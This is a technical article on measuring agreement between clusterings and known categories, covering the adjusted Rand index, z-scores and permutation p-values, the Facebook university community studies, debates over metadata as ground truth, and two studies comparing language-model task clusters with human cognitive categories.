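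The group sizes determine whether the comparisons are nearly uncorrelated. Suppose that, after a shuffle, features A and B have the same label. If the human categories are equally large, this barely changes the chance that A and C also match, because A's label is as common as any other. If the categories are uneven, A probably belongs to a large one, which makes a match with C more likely. With categories that hold a half, a quarter and a quarter of a large set, the chance rises from 0.375 to 0.417. This effect is small, but the number of pairs of comparisons that share a feature grows as $n^3$, so the effect eventually dominates the variance. It cancels if either the clusters or the categories are equally large, because shuffling clusters and shuffling labels produce the same distribution of $w$.

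*A note on the permutation distribution of generalized correlation coefficients* (Zhu and Chen, 2021) covers the case in which both partitions have uneven groups. For sums that compare two tables of pairwise values, including $w$, Zhu and Chen find that the standard deviation grows as $n^{1.5}$. The gain grows as $n^2$, so z grows as $\sqrt{n}$, as it does for an ordinary mean.

The twelve features fall into equal categories of four, so they belong to the faster case. In an example of the slower case, the clusters still have 6, 3 and 3 members, but the human categories also have 6, 3 and 3, and one code feature and one law feature have swapped places. Ten of the twelve features are in the right place in both examples. The table below shows both examples with every cell multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000.

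| Items | Equal categories: ARI | Equal categories: z | Uneven categories: ARI | Uneven categories: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.455 | 3.74 | 0.511 | 4.12 |
| 120 | 0.538 | 48.8 | 0.579 | 35.6 |
| 1,200 | 0.545 | 498 | 0.585 | 146 |
| 12,000 | 0.545 | 4,990 | 0.585 | 479 |

The ARI rises slightly at first and then settles. It rises because an item can't be paired with itself, which matters in small groups. With equal categories, z grows about tenfold at every step. With uneven categories, it grows nearly as fast at first, but the last step multiplies it by only 3.3, close to the square root of ten.

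When a set is large and both partitions have the same number of equally large groups, z is about the ARI times $\sqrt{M}$, or 0.71 times $n$ times the ARI. For 16,000 SAE features, an ARI of 0.01 would give a z of about 113, though almost nobody would call that ARI a match with human categories. For the twelve features, no arrangement of the labels could give a z above 3.74, because their group sizes allow a $w$ of at most 12.

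### Why z does not convert to a normal p-value

A z of 3.74 on the normal curve corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.00009. The true p-value for the twelve features is 56 times as large. The labels can be distributed in only 34,650 ways, few enough to count them all, and 180 of these reach $w = 12$, which gives a p-value of 0.0052.

| $w$ | z | Arrangements | Exact chance of this $w$ or more | Normal curve |
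|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.35 | 4,860 | 0.205 | 0.088 |
| 9 | 1.95 | 1,530 | 0.065 | 0.026 |
| 11 | 3.14 | 540 | 0.021 | 0.0008 |
| 12 | 3.74 | 180 | 0.0052 | 0.00009 |

The distribution is lopsided, with more than half of all arrangements giving $w = 5$, just below the mean, and a thin tail stretching to the right. Red and colleagues consider the normal curve often good enough to judge significance at the 95% level, but here it would make $w = 9$ look significant when it isn't. They warn, citing Brook and Stirling (1984), that extreme z-scores can be orders of magnitude more likely than under a normal distribution. Among their own networks, the smallest departed most from the normal curve.

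Adding more items doesn't always fix this. When the groups within each partition are the same size, $w$ is a linear function of the chi-squared statistic, the standard measure of how far a contingency table departs from independence. Its distribution for large $n$ depends on the number of groups and stays skewed when there are few. With three groups on each side, the chance of landing at least five standard deviations above the mean is about 0.0012, some 4,000 times the normal value, however many items there are. Zhu and Chen prove that the distribution becomes normal under a condition that fails when either partition has equal groups. The normal curve is therefore least reliable in the case where z grows fastest. *Distribution-free consistent independence tests via center-outward ranks and signs* (2019) notes that there was little earlier theory on permutation statistics with a non-normal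 limit.

A large z is still strong evidence of some association. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) shows that the p-value is below $1/(1+z^2)$ for any distribution. For the twelve features this bound is 0.067, far above the true p-value. For a z of 100 it guarantees a p-value below 0.0001.

### Running and reporting a permutation test

For larger sets a researcher can't list every arrangement and has to sample them. The procedure is to keep the clusters fixed, shuffle the labels $m$ times, recompute $w$ after each shuffle, and count the number $b$ of shuffles in which $w$ is at least as large as observed. The p-value is

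$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1} .$$

Using the more obvious formula, $b/m$, is a common mistake, according to *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010). The formula estimates the tail probability without bias but ignores the estimate's uncertainty, so a test based on it usually produces too many false positives. The paper shows that with 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the real false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The formula can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which is impossible when a researcher lists all the arrangements, because the observed one is always among them.

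The error matters little in a single test but becomes serious across many. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will get a p-value of zero, which stays zero after any correction for multiple testing. An interpretability researcher who tests every layer of a model, several SAEs and several numbers of clusters faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If the researcher reports only the best match, each shuffle has to go through the same search for a best match.

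*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains when $(b+1)/(m+1)$ is exact. In essence, the shuffles must all be distinct and exclude the original arrangement. Most software draws each shuffle independently and may repeat one, which makes the p-value slightly too high and the test conservative. With thousands of items, repeats are so rare that this hardly matters. A more basic requirement is that the items are interchangeable if there is no association, which is doubtful when an SAE has learned several near-copies of one feature.

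The smallest p-value that $m$ shuffles can give is $1/(m+1)$, which is 0.001 for 999 shuffles and 0.0001 for 9,999. For the twelve features, about five of 999 shuffles would reach $w = 12$, giving a p-value of about 0.006. When no shuffle reaches the observed value, the researcher should report only $1/(m+1)$ and $m$. Using z and the normal curve instead could give a p-value with hundreds of zeros, but it would rely on the far tail, where the normal curve fits worst.

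Estimating z takes far fewer shuffles than estimating a very small p-value, because z needs only the mean and standard deviation from the shuffles. For indices without a convenient variance formula, such as Jaccard, Red and colleagues typically used 10,000 shuffles, even for networks with more than 10,000 nodes. They checked that 5,000 shuffles gave the same z-scores to about two significant figures.

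### Whether there is agreement, and how much

The ARI measures how close the match is and z helps show whether chance could explain it, so a study that reports only one leaves the other question open. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* observes that standardised scores become very large when there are many items, and suggests that the adjusted index may then be preferable. Neither number shows how precisely the ARI has been estimated. For the twelve features, the standard deviation of 0.12 across shuffles measures how much the ARI varies around zero when there is no association, and isn't a margin of error for the observed 0.455.

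Red and colleagues nevertheless used z to rank how strongly different attributes of students matched the communities in a friendship network. They concede that this may make them guilty of "one of the major sins of statistical analysis", since a z-score is normally used to reject a null hypothesis, not to measure a correlation. They used it because their communities and attributes had little information in common, so two partitions could be far apart by any measure of distance and still agree far more than shuffling would explain. Across 60 comparisons, the ARI tended to rise with z, but some very small ARIs came with large z-scores.

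They argue in defence that $w$, the quantity they standardise, counts similarities between the partitions, whereas a chi-squared statistic responds to any departure from independence. Without a specific model of how communities and attributes are related, they consider this a reasonable way to proceed, "if done with caution". They acknowledge that $w$ and chi-squared are equivalent when all groups are equally large, which weakens the first part of the defence. They also say that z-scores have limitations, particularly for comparing networks of different sizes.

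Comparing z-scores within one network removes the differences in $n$. *Social Structure of Facebook Networks* (2011) does this by converting the z-scores of several attributes into shares of their sum, separately for each network. But the attributes can still differ in their group sizes, which alone can change z a great deal. The two examples in the table of growing sets have the same clusters and could be two attributes of the same 12,000 items. The equal categories would receive 91% of the summed z-scores and the uneven ones 9%, even though the uneven categories have the higher ARI.

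## What did network scientists learn from comparing communities with known attributes?

Network scientists compare communities of people with their members' known attributes, much as interpretability researchers compare clusters of features with human categories. Red and colleagues did this with the complete Facebook networks of five American universities from September 2005, which the company supplied. (Other papers often cite the study as Traud et al., using the first author's earlier name.) Each node is a user, and each link is a friendship that both users confirmed. Many users also stated their major, residence, class year and high school.

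For each university, Red and colleagues took the largest connected part of the network and searched for the partition with the highest modularity. They then compared it with the groups defined by each attribute, mainly using z-Rand, which measures how many standard deviations the agreement is above the average for randomly shuffled labels.

### Caltech and its Houses

The algorithm divided Caltech's 762 connected users into 12 communities. Social life at the university centers on its residential Houses, and each community had one dominant House.

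| Attribute | Rand index | Rand index expected from shuffling | ARI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.8391 | 0.7421 | 0.376 | 201 |
| Class year | 0.7199 | 0.7176 | 0.0080 | 6.7 |
| Major | 0.7785 | 0.7771 | 0.0063 | 4.0 |

The Rand index is much higher for major than for class year, but the ARI and z are both higher for class year. The Rand index expected by chance, which can be calculated from the published Rand index and ARI, explains the reversal. Class years are larger groups than majors, so about 16% of all pairs of users had the same entry for class year and only about 7% for major. Grouping by major therefore separates more pairs, which here raises the Rand index even without any real match. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance leaves little of either score.

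Class year and major match the communities to a statistically significant degree, but very weakly. Only House has an ARI well above zero, and its 0.376 is still far from a perfect match. Part of the shortfall probably comes from Avery House, which at the time accepted members of all the other Houses. Its residents turned up in many different communities.

The published ARI for high school is 0.0085 and the z-score is −0.55. At least one must be wrong, because the two measures have the same numerator and so must have the same sign. Neither is safe to rely on. When Red and colleagues left out users with missing entries, they got z-scores of 0.77 and 0.31, which give no evidence that high school matters to Caltech's communities.

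They also checked whether the ranking depended on the details of the algorithm. A weaker version found 7 communities instead of 12, with a modularity of 0.359 instead of 0.400. House still came first by a wide margin, followed by class year and major.

### Class year at the other universities

At the other four universities, class year matched the communities best and residence came second.

| University | Connected users | Communities | z, class year | z, residence | z, high school | z, major |
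|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 6,575 | 12 | 1,058 | 58 | 15.6 | 15.0 |
| Georgetown | 9,388 | 33 | 1,543 | 149 | 26.1 | 5.9 |
| Oklahoma | 17,420 | 5 | 207 | 71 | 18.5 | 3.8 |
| North Carolina | 18,158 | 5 | 778 | 113 | 15.9 | 8.0 |

Princeton's z-score of 1,058 for class year is five times Caltech's z-score for House. But when Red and colleagues drew each community as a pie chart, Princeton's match with class year looked weaker than Caltech's match with House. This supports their warning against comparing z-scores between networks of different sizes.

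A simple correction for size doesn't solve the problem, because z can grow roughly in proportion to the number of items or only to its square root. Princeton's network is 8.6 times as large as Caltech's. Scaled to Caltech's size, Princeton's z would be about 123 if growth is proportional and about 360 if it follows the square root, so it could be below or above Caltech's 201. Red and colleagues list ARIs by attribute only for Caltech, so their tables don't show which match is closer.

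### What to do with missing labels

Many users left some fields blank. At Oklahoma, 10,217 of the 17,420 connected users gave no residence. Red and colleagues handled such users in three ways, always keeping the communities found from the full network:

- Inclusion treats "missing" as one more category, as in the two tables above.
- Pairwise removal drops the users who left blank the attribute under study.
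- Listwise removal drops everyone who left any of the four attributes blank.

Inclusion is the crudest option, because it groups people who may have nothing in common except an empty field. At Oklahoma it puts 34% of all pairs of users in the same "residence" merely because neither user named one. The choice of method can change a score a great deal:

| z-score | Inclusion | Pairwise removal | Listwise removal |
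|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, House | 201 | 285 | 249 |
| Caltech, class year | 6.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Georgetown, high school | 26.1 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Oklahoma, residence | 71 | 187 | 160 |
| Oklahoma, major | 3.8 | 16.4 | 26.1 |

At Georgetown, most of the apparent match between communities and high school disappears when users who left the high school field blank are excluded. Those users were probably concentrated in certain communities, which has little to do with where anyone went to school. At Oklahoma, excluding users who left the residence field blank makes the match with residence much more significant, even though it removes more than half of the users.

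Listwise removal has a different problem, which is that people who fill in every field may differ from those who don't. At Oklahoma it leaves only 5,510 users, and the z-score for major rises from 16.4 to 26.1, even though a smaller sample would normally lower it.

The main findings hold under all three treatments. House ranks first at Caltech, and class year does everywhere else. The order of the weaker attributes is less stable, with major and high school changing places at Princeton, Georgetown and Oklahoma.

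The same issue arises with SAE features whose meaning nobody can clearly identify. Putting them all in an "unclear" category would create a large group with no common concept. Dropping them would leave only the features that are easiest to interpret, which may make the match with human categories look better than it is.

### One hundred universities

*Social Structure of Facebook Networks* extended the comparison to 100 American colleges and universities, using data from the same month. It used six variants of modularity maximisation on each network to check that the broad results didn't depend on one algorithm. Class year was the strongest attribute almost everywhere. The exceptions were Rice, Caltech and the University of California, Santa Cruz, where residence was strongest. Some results changed when men and women were analysed separately. At Notre Dame, for example, class year was strongest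 in the full network, but residence was strongest among men.

An attribute can strongly affect individual friendships but have little effect on how a network divides into communities. The study also fitted statistical models of individual friendships at the 16 smallest institutions. In the model that allowed for friends of friends becoming friends, having attended the same high school raised the odds of a friendship more than sharing any other attribute did, at all 16. But high school was only weakly related to the communities. Few students at a small college come from the same high school, so even a strong effect on those few pairs hardly changes how the whole network divides. Similarly, a human concept could closely connect a handful of SAE features but barely affect a partition of thousands.

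The method also helps explain why class year matched the detected communities well. Standard modularity tends to miss small groups, and the study acknowledges that this arguably favours large structures such as class years. An algorithm set to find smaller communities might have produced a closer match with residence or major.

Neither Facebook study shows what causes the communities. Students' high school and usually their class year are set before they make friends at university, so those attributes may influence the friendships but can't result from them. Residence and major can influence friendships but can also result from them, since friends may decide to live together or take the same subject.

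### Are known attributes the right answer?

The Facebook studies used attributes to interpret communities, while other researchers treated attributes as "ground truth", the correct grouping, and graded algorithms on how well they recovered it. Yang and Leskovec argued for this approach in *Defining and Evaluating Network Communities based on Ground-truth* (2012). They collected 230 networks whose members state which groups they belong to, and used those groups to evaluate 13 structural definitions of a community. They hoped to replace anecdotal evaluation with large quantitative comparisons.

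Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, tested the assumption behind this approach by running eleven detection methods on a wide range of networks. They measured agreement with normalised mutual information (NMI), which rescales mutual information to run from 0 to 1 but, unlike the AMI, doesn't correct for chance. Scores were fairly high on the small networks traditionally used to test algorithms. On large networks they rarely exceeded 0.3, and on some they were below 0.1. Even these scores are on the high side, because Hric and colleagues reported the best score across each method's levels and settings.

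They also examined groups individually, matching each known group to the detected community with the largest overlap. They measured overlap as the number of members in both divided by the number in at least one. With the Louvain algorithm, the average overlap was 0.68 for a karate club of 34 people and 0.07 for one of two large datasets from the blogging site LiveJournal.

Hric and colleagues' data included the same 100 Facebook networks. Class year again matched the communities best, but they concluded that the algorithms could not recover groups based on any of the students' attributes well. This is compatible with z-scores above 1,000, which rule out chance but don't mean that any community closely resembles a class year.

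Poor optimisation is an obvious possible cause of low scores. Hric and colleagues checked this on a map of the Internet with 46,676 nodes, each a network under one operator's control, using countries as the known groups. Grouping the nodes by country gave a modularity of 0.384, while the best partition that Louvain found reached 0.518. Louvain maximises modularity, so poor optimisation doesn't explain why its partition differed from the countries. Hric and colleagues saw two possible explanations, that either researchers have the wrong idea of what a community looks like or links alone don't contain enough information to recover the known groups.

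In *Structure and inference in annotated networks*, Newman and Clauset (2015) proposed another explanation: a network can have several good divisions, and an algorithm may return one that doesn't suit the purpose. They divided the same Internet map into five communities several times without using countries, and the NMI ranged from 0.398 to 0.626. They then used a method in which a node's country can influence its probability of belonging to each community. The method estimates the strength of this influence from the links, and the estimate can be zero. With this method, the NMI rose to 0.870.

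Newman and Clauset tested whether the method just copies the labels it is given. They used it to divide a friendship network of 795 school students into two groups. When given the students' grade levels, it separated the middle school from the high school (NMI 0.881). When given their ethnicity, it produced one group of mainly black students and one of mainly white students (0.820). When given their gender, it found no division by gender (0.003), so it doesn't follow labels that the links don't support.

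However, the score of 0.870 is less impressive than it sounds. In Newman and Clauset's version of NMI, a score of 1 means that an item's label completely determines its community, even if each community combines many labels. Five communities that each contained dozens of whole countries would score 1. Their ARI would be much lower, because the ARI penalises a partition for merging categories. The method also used the country labels as input when it searched for communities. The result is good evidence that the Internet is divided along national borders, but not that an algorithm without the labels would find this division.

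### What a low score can mean

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, list four reasons why communities may fail to match a set of labels:

- The labels have nothing to do with the structure of the network.
- The labels and the communities reflect different aspects of the structure.
- The network has no communities, or they are too weak to detect.
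- The algorithm performed poorly.

They observe that most researchers assume the last of these. A low score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct, but a clear match is reasonable evidence that the labels are related to the links in some way.

The karate club network shows that labels and communities can reflect different structures. The club split after a dispute between its president and its instructor, and researchers usually treat the two factions as the correct answer. Peel and colleagues fitted a stochastic block model, in which the probability of a link between two people depends only on their groups. The model's best division separated a few well-connected leaders from their followers, and the division into factions ranked second. Under a variant that allows for differences in how many links people have, the factions were the best division. The variant therefore looks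 better when judged against the factions, but the original model might have looked better on the same network if the only available labels had identified the club's four officers. Rankings of SAEs or clustering algorithms by their match with one set of human categories could likewise depend on which categories were chosen.

A mismatch between the clusters and the known groups can also be informative. Most algorithms put one member of the karate club in the wrong faction. He had supported the president and had more friends on that side, but he joined the instructor's faction because he was two weeks away from his black belt exam and would have had to start again as a novice in the president's new club.

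Communities can also exist without being detectable. Fortunato and Hric's user guide, *Community detection in networks* (2016), describes a standard artificial test with four groups of 32 nodes and an average of 16 links per node. The groups exist as long as nodes average fewer than 12 links outside their own group, which is roughly the number random linking would give. In theory, however, no method can do better than guessing once that number passes about 9. This limit applies strictly only to infinitely large groups, but popular algorithms fail at about the same point. Many methods also find communities in random networks that have none, and the guide strongly encourages testing new algorithms on such networks.

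Peel and colleagues support their argument with two theorems. The first is that a network doesn't determine its own ground truth, because different processes, each with its own true groups, can generate exactly the same links. The second, a "no free lunch" theorem, is that every method has the same average accuracy, measured by the AMI, over all possible community detection problems. Its proof applies to clustering in general. This second theorem has limited practical importance because the average gives equal weight to problems that nobody will ever meet. As Peel and colleagues point out, one method can still be better than another for a particular kind of network.

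### Testing the labels without clustering

Their blockmodel entropy significance test asks whether labels are relevant to a network without running a clustering algorithm at all. This rules out a bad algorithm as the reason for a negative result. The test begins by grouping the nodes by label. For each pair of groups $r$ and $s$, with $n_r$ and $n_s$ nodes and $m_{rs}$ links between them, it estimates the probability of a link as

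$$\hat{\omega}_{rs} = \frac{m_{rs}}{n_r n_s}.$$

Each link within a group counts twice. The test then calculates the entropy, which is the number of bits needed to record all the links given these probabilities:

$$H \approx -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r,s}\Big[m_{rs}\log_2\hat{\omega}_{rs} + (n_rn_s - m_{rs})\log_2(1-\hat{\omega}_{rs})\Big].$$

If people were linked to everyone who shared their label and to nobody else, the labels would determine every link and the entropy would be about 0. The test then shuffles the labels many times and recalculates the entropy each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an entropy at least as low as that of the real labels.

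In simulations, the test identified relevant labels even when the communities were too weak for any algorithm to detect from the links alone, so a low p-value doesn't mean that clustering would recover the labels.

Peel and colleagues applied the test to nine networks of malaria parasite genes. When they labeled each gene by the parasite it came from, the p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.59, and only one was below 0.05. A different classification of the same genes gave p-values below 0.00001 in all nine networks. A poor match between communities and parasite of origin would therefore not be evidence against the clustering algorithm.

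Peel and colleagues also tested five attributes of lawyers at one firm against networks of friendship, collaboration and advice. Status and office were highly significant in all three networks. They conclude that all five attributes are relevant, so none should be called the ground truth. The evidence for law school is weak. Its p-values ranged from 0.13 to 0.92 under the basic model, and they fell below 0.05 under only one of four models. The choice of model also affected the result for gender in the advice network, where the p-value was 0.010 under the basic model and 0.205 under one that allows for some lawyers having more links than others.

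A second tool, the neoSBM, starts by putting each node in the group given by its label. It then gradually lowers the penalty for moving nodes to other groups and tracks how the partition changes until it reaches the best one. Smooth improvement suggests that the labels and communities reflect related structure, while sudden jumps suggest separate structures. In the lawyers' friendship network, the partition improved smoothly when it started from law school, but with a jump when it started from office. Peel and colleagues infer that law school is closer to the network's large-scale organisation. This is hard to reconcile with the entropy test, in which office was highly significant and law school was not. Smooth improvement may instead mean that the labels were a poor division to begin with, so the partition could easily move away from them.

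### Using labels and structure together

Fortunato and Hric conclude that researchers should not use attributes indiscriminately as ground truth. Even where attributes predict links well, they rarely correspond to communities one to one, and some are little more than noise. Fortunato and Hric also question the purpose of demanding a perfect match, since people use clustering partly to improve on existing classifications and a perfect match would only reproduce them.

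A good match with known attributes can also lead researchers to miss finer structure. In a well-known network of American political blogs, algorithms find a liberal group and a conservative group, which researchers took as a sign of success. Peel and colleagues note that splitting both groups into smaller ones describes the network better, and suggest that researchers overlooked the smaller groups partly because of the neat political labels. Clusters of SAE features that match broad human categories could likewise contain finer divisions that nobody has labeled.

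Fortunato and Hric recommend combining attributes with links to find better communities, as Newman and Clauset do. But labels that help form a neural network's clusters can't also serve as an independent check on whether those clusters match human categories. A test could avoid this problem by labeling only some of the items, which Newman and Clauset's method allows, and measuring the match on the rest.

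## Do tasks that share a model's components group as human cognitive categories do?

Two studies compared groupings inside language models with categories from cognitive science and got opposite answers. Han and colleagues clustered tasks by the neurons they rely on, and the clusters matched the human categories with an ARI of 0.78. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, clustered cognitive skills and got ARIs between about −0.05 and 0.08, close to the 0 expected by chance. Both studies used four human categories and about 50 items, so the number of categories or items doesn't explain the gap.

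| | Han and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 46 tasks | 53 skills |
| Human categories | Language 8, formal reasoning 20, physical reasoning 9, social reasoning 9 | Memory and attention 16, executive function 17, language 12, social cognition 8 |
| Models | Six, with 24 to 123 billion parameters | Three from the Llama-2 family, with about 7 billion |
| Components | Single neurons | Whole weight matrices |
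| Clustering | Tree cut into four | Louvain |
| ARI | 0.78 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

### Tasks grouped by shared neurons

Each task in the first study consists of minimal pairs, which are nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", for example, and "The key on the table" calls for "is". Han and colleagues ran both prompts through a model and gave each neuron $i$ a score:

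$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i} .$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the model's preference for the original prompt's answer over the alternative's. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and influences the answer. This method, called attribution patching, uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt.

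For each task, they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks' neuron sets with the Jaccard index. They included a task for a model only if the model got both prompts right in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. They averaged the overlaps across models, linked each task to its five nearest neighbours, built a tree by average linkage and cut it into four clusters.

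Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. The difference was statistically significant in all six models and all four domains. But 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, so both the 12.9% and the ARI mainly reflect that domain.

An ARI of 0.78 doesn't establish Han and colleagues' claim that the clustering recovered the four domains, because very different clusterings can produce that score. The ARI would be 0.78 if three formal tasks were grouped with the language tasks and one language task with the social tasks, leaving 42 of the 46 tasks in the right place. It would also be 0.78 if one cluster held all the physical and social tasks and a single formal task had a cluster to itself, even though that clustering would entirely miss the distinction between physical and social reasoning. The contingency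 table would show which case is closer to the actual clustering. The overlaps do suggest some separation, since physical tasks shared 12.7% of their neurons with each other and 4.7% with other domains, while social tasks shared 8.6% and 3.0%.

The main text gives p < 0.0001 for the ARI, and the supplement gives a permutation p < 0.001. The methods describe 10,000 shuffles for the difference in overlap but no test for the ARI, so the exact p-value is unclear. The two values are compatible, and the difference matters little because an ARI of 0.78 would be about 22 standard deviations above the shuffled average. This estimate assumes that the clusters are the same sizes as the domains and treats closely related tasks as interchangeable.

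The choice to cut the tree into four clusters matters more. Suppose a cut into six had split formal reasoning into arithmetic, logic and code, the subgroups Han and colleagues use, and had kept the other domains whole. The ARI would be only 0.65, even though no cluster mixed two domains. The published score therefore isn't evidence that the model's tasks naturally fall into four groups.

### Skills grouped by shared weight matrices

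Bhandari and colleagues used earlier literature to sort skills such as planning, working memory and empathy into four categories. They took up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice question sets and had ChatGPT 3.5 pick the skills needed to answer each question. They recorded the results in a table $S$, where $S_{ij}$ is the number of questions in set $j$ that need skill $i$.

They then pruned the model separately for each question set, removing the weights that mattered least for its questions. The components they studied were the attention and feedforward weight matrices, of which each layer has seven. For question set $j$ and matrix $k$ they calculated

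$$D_{jk} = \left(1 - |\Delta\text{acc}_j|\right) \times \text{share of matrix } k\text{'s weights that survive pruning},$$

where $\Delta\text{acc}_j$ is the change in accuracy that pruning causes. Multiplying the tables links skills to matrices, and multiplying the result by its own transpose links skills to each other:

$$P = (SD)(SD)^{\top} = S\,(DD^{\top})\,S^{\top} .$$

Two skills are strongly linked if the question sets that need them rely on the same matrices. Bhandari and colleagues pruned this dense network, used the Louvain algorithm to find communities in it, and compared those communities with the four cognitive categories. The ARI was near zero for all three models, with two pruning strategies and at every level of pruning. The AMI, normalized by the larger entropy, was also near zero, ranging from −0.05 to 0.10.

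These scores are close to those expected from shuffling, but some may be slightly higher. With four communities of about equal size, the ARI would have a standard deviation of about 0.027 under shuffling, so a score of 0.08 would be about three standard deviations above zero. One such score among so many settings is weak evidence of an association, and even if the association were real, an ARI of 0.08 would indicate a very poor match.

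Bhandari and colleagues conclude that language models lack the localised specialisation of the human brain and are more like the brains of birds and small mammals, where specialised regions depend heavily on one another. A near-zero adjusted Rand index (ARI) supports this conclusion only if their method would have found specialisation if it existed.

### Why the two scores differ

The number of clusters can't explain the gap. If Louvain had split every human category in half, giving eight pure communities, the ARI would still have been 0.56.

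The way Bhandari and colleagues built the skill network is a more likely cause. The model enters the formula for $P$ only through $DD^{\top}$, and ChatGPT's annotations determine the rest. If pruning left the same share of any given matrix for all 174 question sets, the link between two skills would be proportional to the product of their total question counts. Modularity uses that same weight as its chance baseline, so Louvain would have no communities to find. The shares do vary, and Bhandari and colleagues found that the question sets fall into distinguishable groups by what pruning removed. But the less the shares vary, the closer the network comes to having no communities.

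The annotations also link skills from different human categories, regardless of how the model is organised inside. For example, a mathematics question may need both reasoning, an executive function, and working memory, which belongs to another category. Some skills, such as echoic memory (the brief memory of a sound) and auditory processing speed, hardly apply to written questions. Their positions in the network probably reflect how ChatGPT labelled the questions more than anything about Llama-2.

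The components are also large. A weight matrix in these models has millions of weights, and $D_{jk}$ records how many survive but not which ones, so two question sets could rely on completely different weights in the same matrix and look identical. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows that differences between tasks that are obvious among neurons can disappear in larger components. In Gemma-2 models, using one attribution method, any two tasks shared most of their important large components, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00. Among neurons, overlaps in all the models were at most 0.19, except between two closely related sets of science questions.

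Han and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed how many neurons they kept. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between domains when they kept the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times when they kept the top 5%. The domain pattern is therefore strongest among a very small share of neurons, so a summary of entire matrices would be unlikely to show it.

The models' ability may also matter. Han and colleagues excluded tasks that a model couldn't do, while Bhandari and colleagues used all 174 question sets with much smaller models. If a model mostly guesses on a set of questions, it may have no mechanism for answering them that pruning could reveal.

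Even with the same models and tasks, the answer can depend on how similarity is measured. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared tasks about the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, with tasks that use language for something else, such as tracking which object is in which box. For each task they found a circuit, defined as the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance. The median overlap was 0.15 between circuits for two form tasks and 0.11 between circuits for one task of each kind. Clustering the tasks by overlap mixed the two kinds.

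They then measured how well one task's circuit could perform another task, which they call cross-task faithfulness. To do this, they kept the circuit's connections intact and replaced the activations in the rest of the model with those from a corrupted prompt. Clustering by this measure put all five form tasks in a cluster of their own, whether the circuits were made of connections, larger components or neurons.

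Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure because it gives more weight to important components, while overlap counts every component in a circuit equally. Their argument seems right for circuits that include many marginal components. It also helps reconcile their overlap results with those of Han and colleagues, who kept so few neurons that nearly all were important.

Together, these differences make the near-zero ARI weak evidence against specialisation among neurons. The ARI of 0.78 comes from a more direct measurement, but it is also difficult to interpret.

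### Do the clusters reflect cognition or prompt format?

Many of the 46 tasks closely resemble one another. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case, and three of the social tasks also use templates with two solved examples. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks cover every combination of three choices: addition and subtraction or multiplication and division, two or three numbers, and symbols or words. Clusters could therefore match the domains because the prompts look alike.

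Attribution patching removes part of this problem. Both prompts in a minimal pair have the same template, so a neuron that responds only to the template activates equally on both and scores zero. But a neuron that helps the model choose between the labels in the solved examples would still score highly, and any task with that format might use it.

Other studies show that prompt format can affect how tasks group. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tasks that shared a multiple-choice format had some of the highest overlaps in large components. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that each cluster of prompts contained only one task, and many contained only one variant of it. In GPT-2, for example, prompts about who receives an object formed separate clusters depending on whether they mentioned two people or three.

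Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, provide evidence on both sides. They trained a small model from scratch and applied attribution patching at every step, using 14 tasks based on those of Han and colleagues. Before any training, two nearly identical grammar tasks shared 15.3% of their top neurons, where random sets would share 1%, so similar tasks can overlap before a model has learned anything. But for most of the first 85 training steps, four physical tasks shared about as many neurons with each other as with tasks from other domains. If Li and Li kept the common template for these tasks, the template alone wasn't enough to group them.

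Han and colleagues' main reply to this kind of objection is a test on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The model got both prompts right in 77% of pairs on the language tasks, but in only 3% to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning. Overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap between domains, but the ratio fell to 1.57 without the language tasks (p = 0.05). Because GPT-2 saw the same prompts as the large models, Han and colleagues conclude that the grouping depends on being able to solve the tasks.

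The comparison with GPT-2 is useful but inconclusive evidence. GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair, so its attribution scores for reasoning may be mostly noise. The test rules out a grouping that the data and method would produce in any model, but not one that a capable model produces because it detects the format. Han and colleagues describe GPT-2's effect as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but the effect sizes they report are 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models. They report no ARI for GPT-2, which would have been the most direct comparison with 0.78.

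Their other reply is to cluster the tasks by the text of the prompts, using the same procedure:

| Similarity between tasks | ARI with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Shared top neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input embeddings | 0.04 |

The neurons match the domains much better than any of these measures do. But sentence embeddings reach 0.39 without any information from the models under study, so zero is too low a baseline for judging the 0.78.

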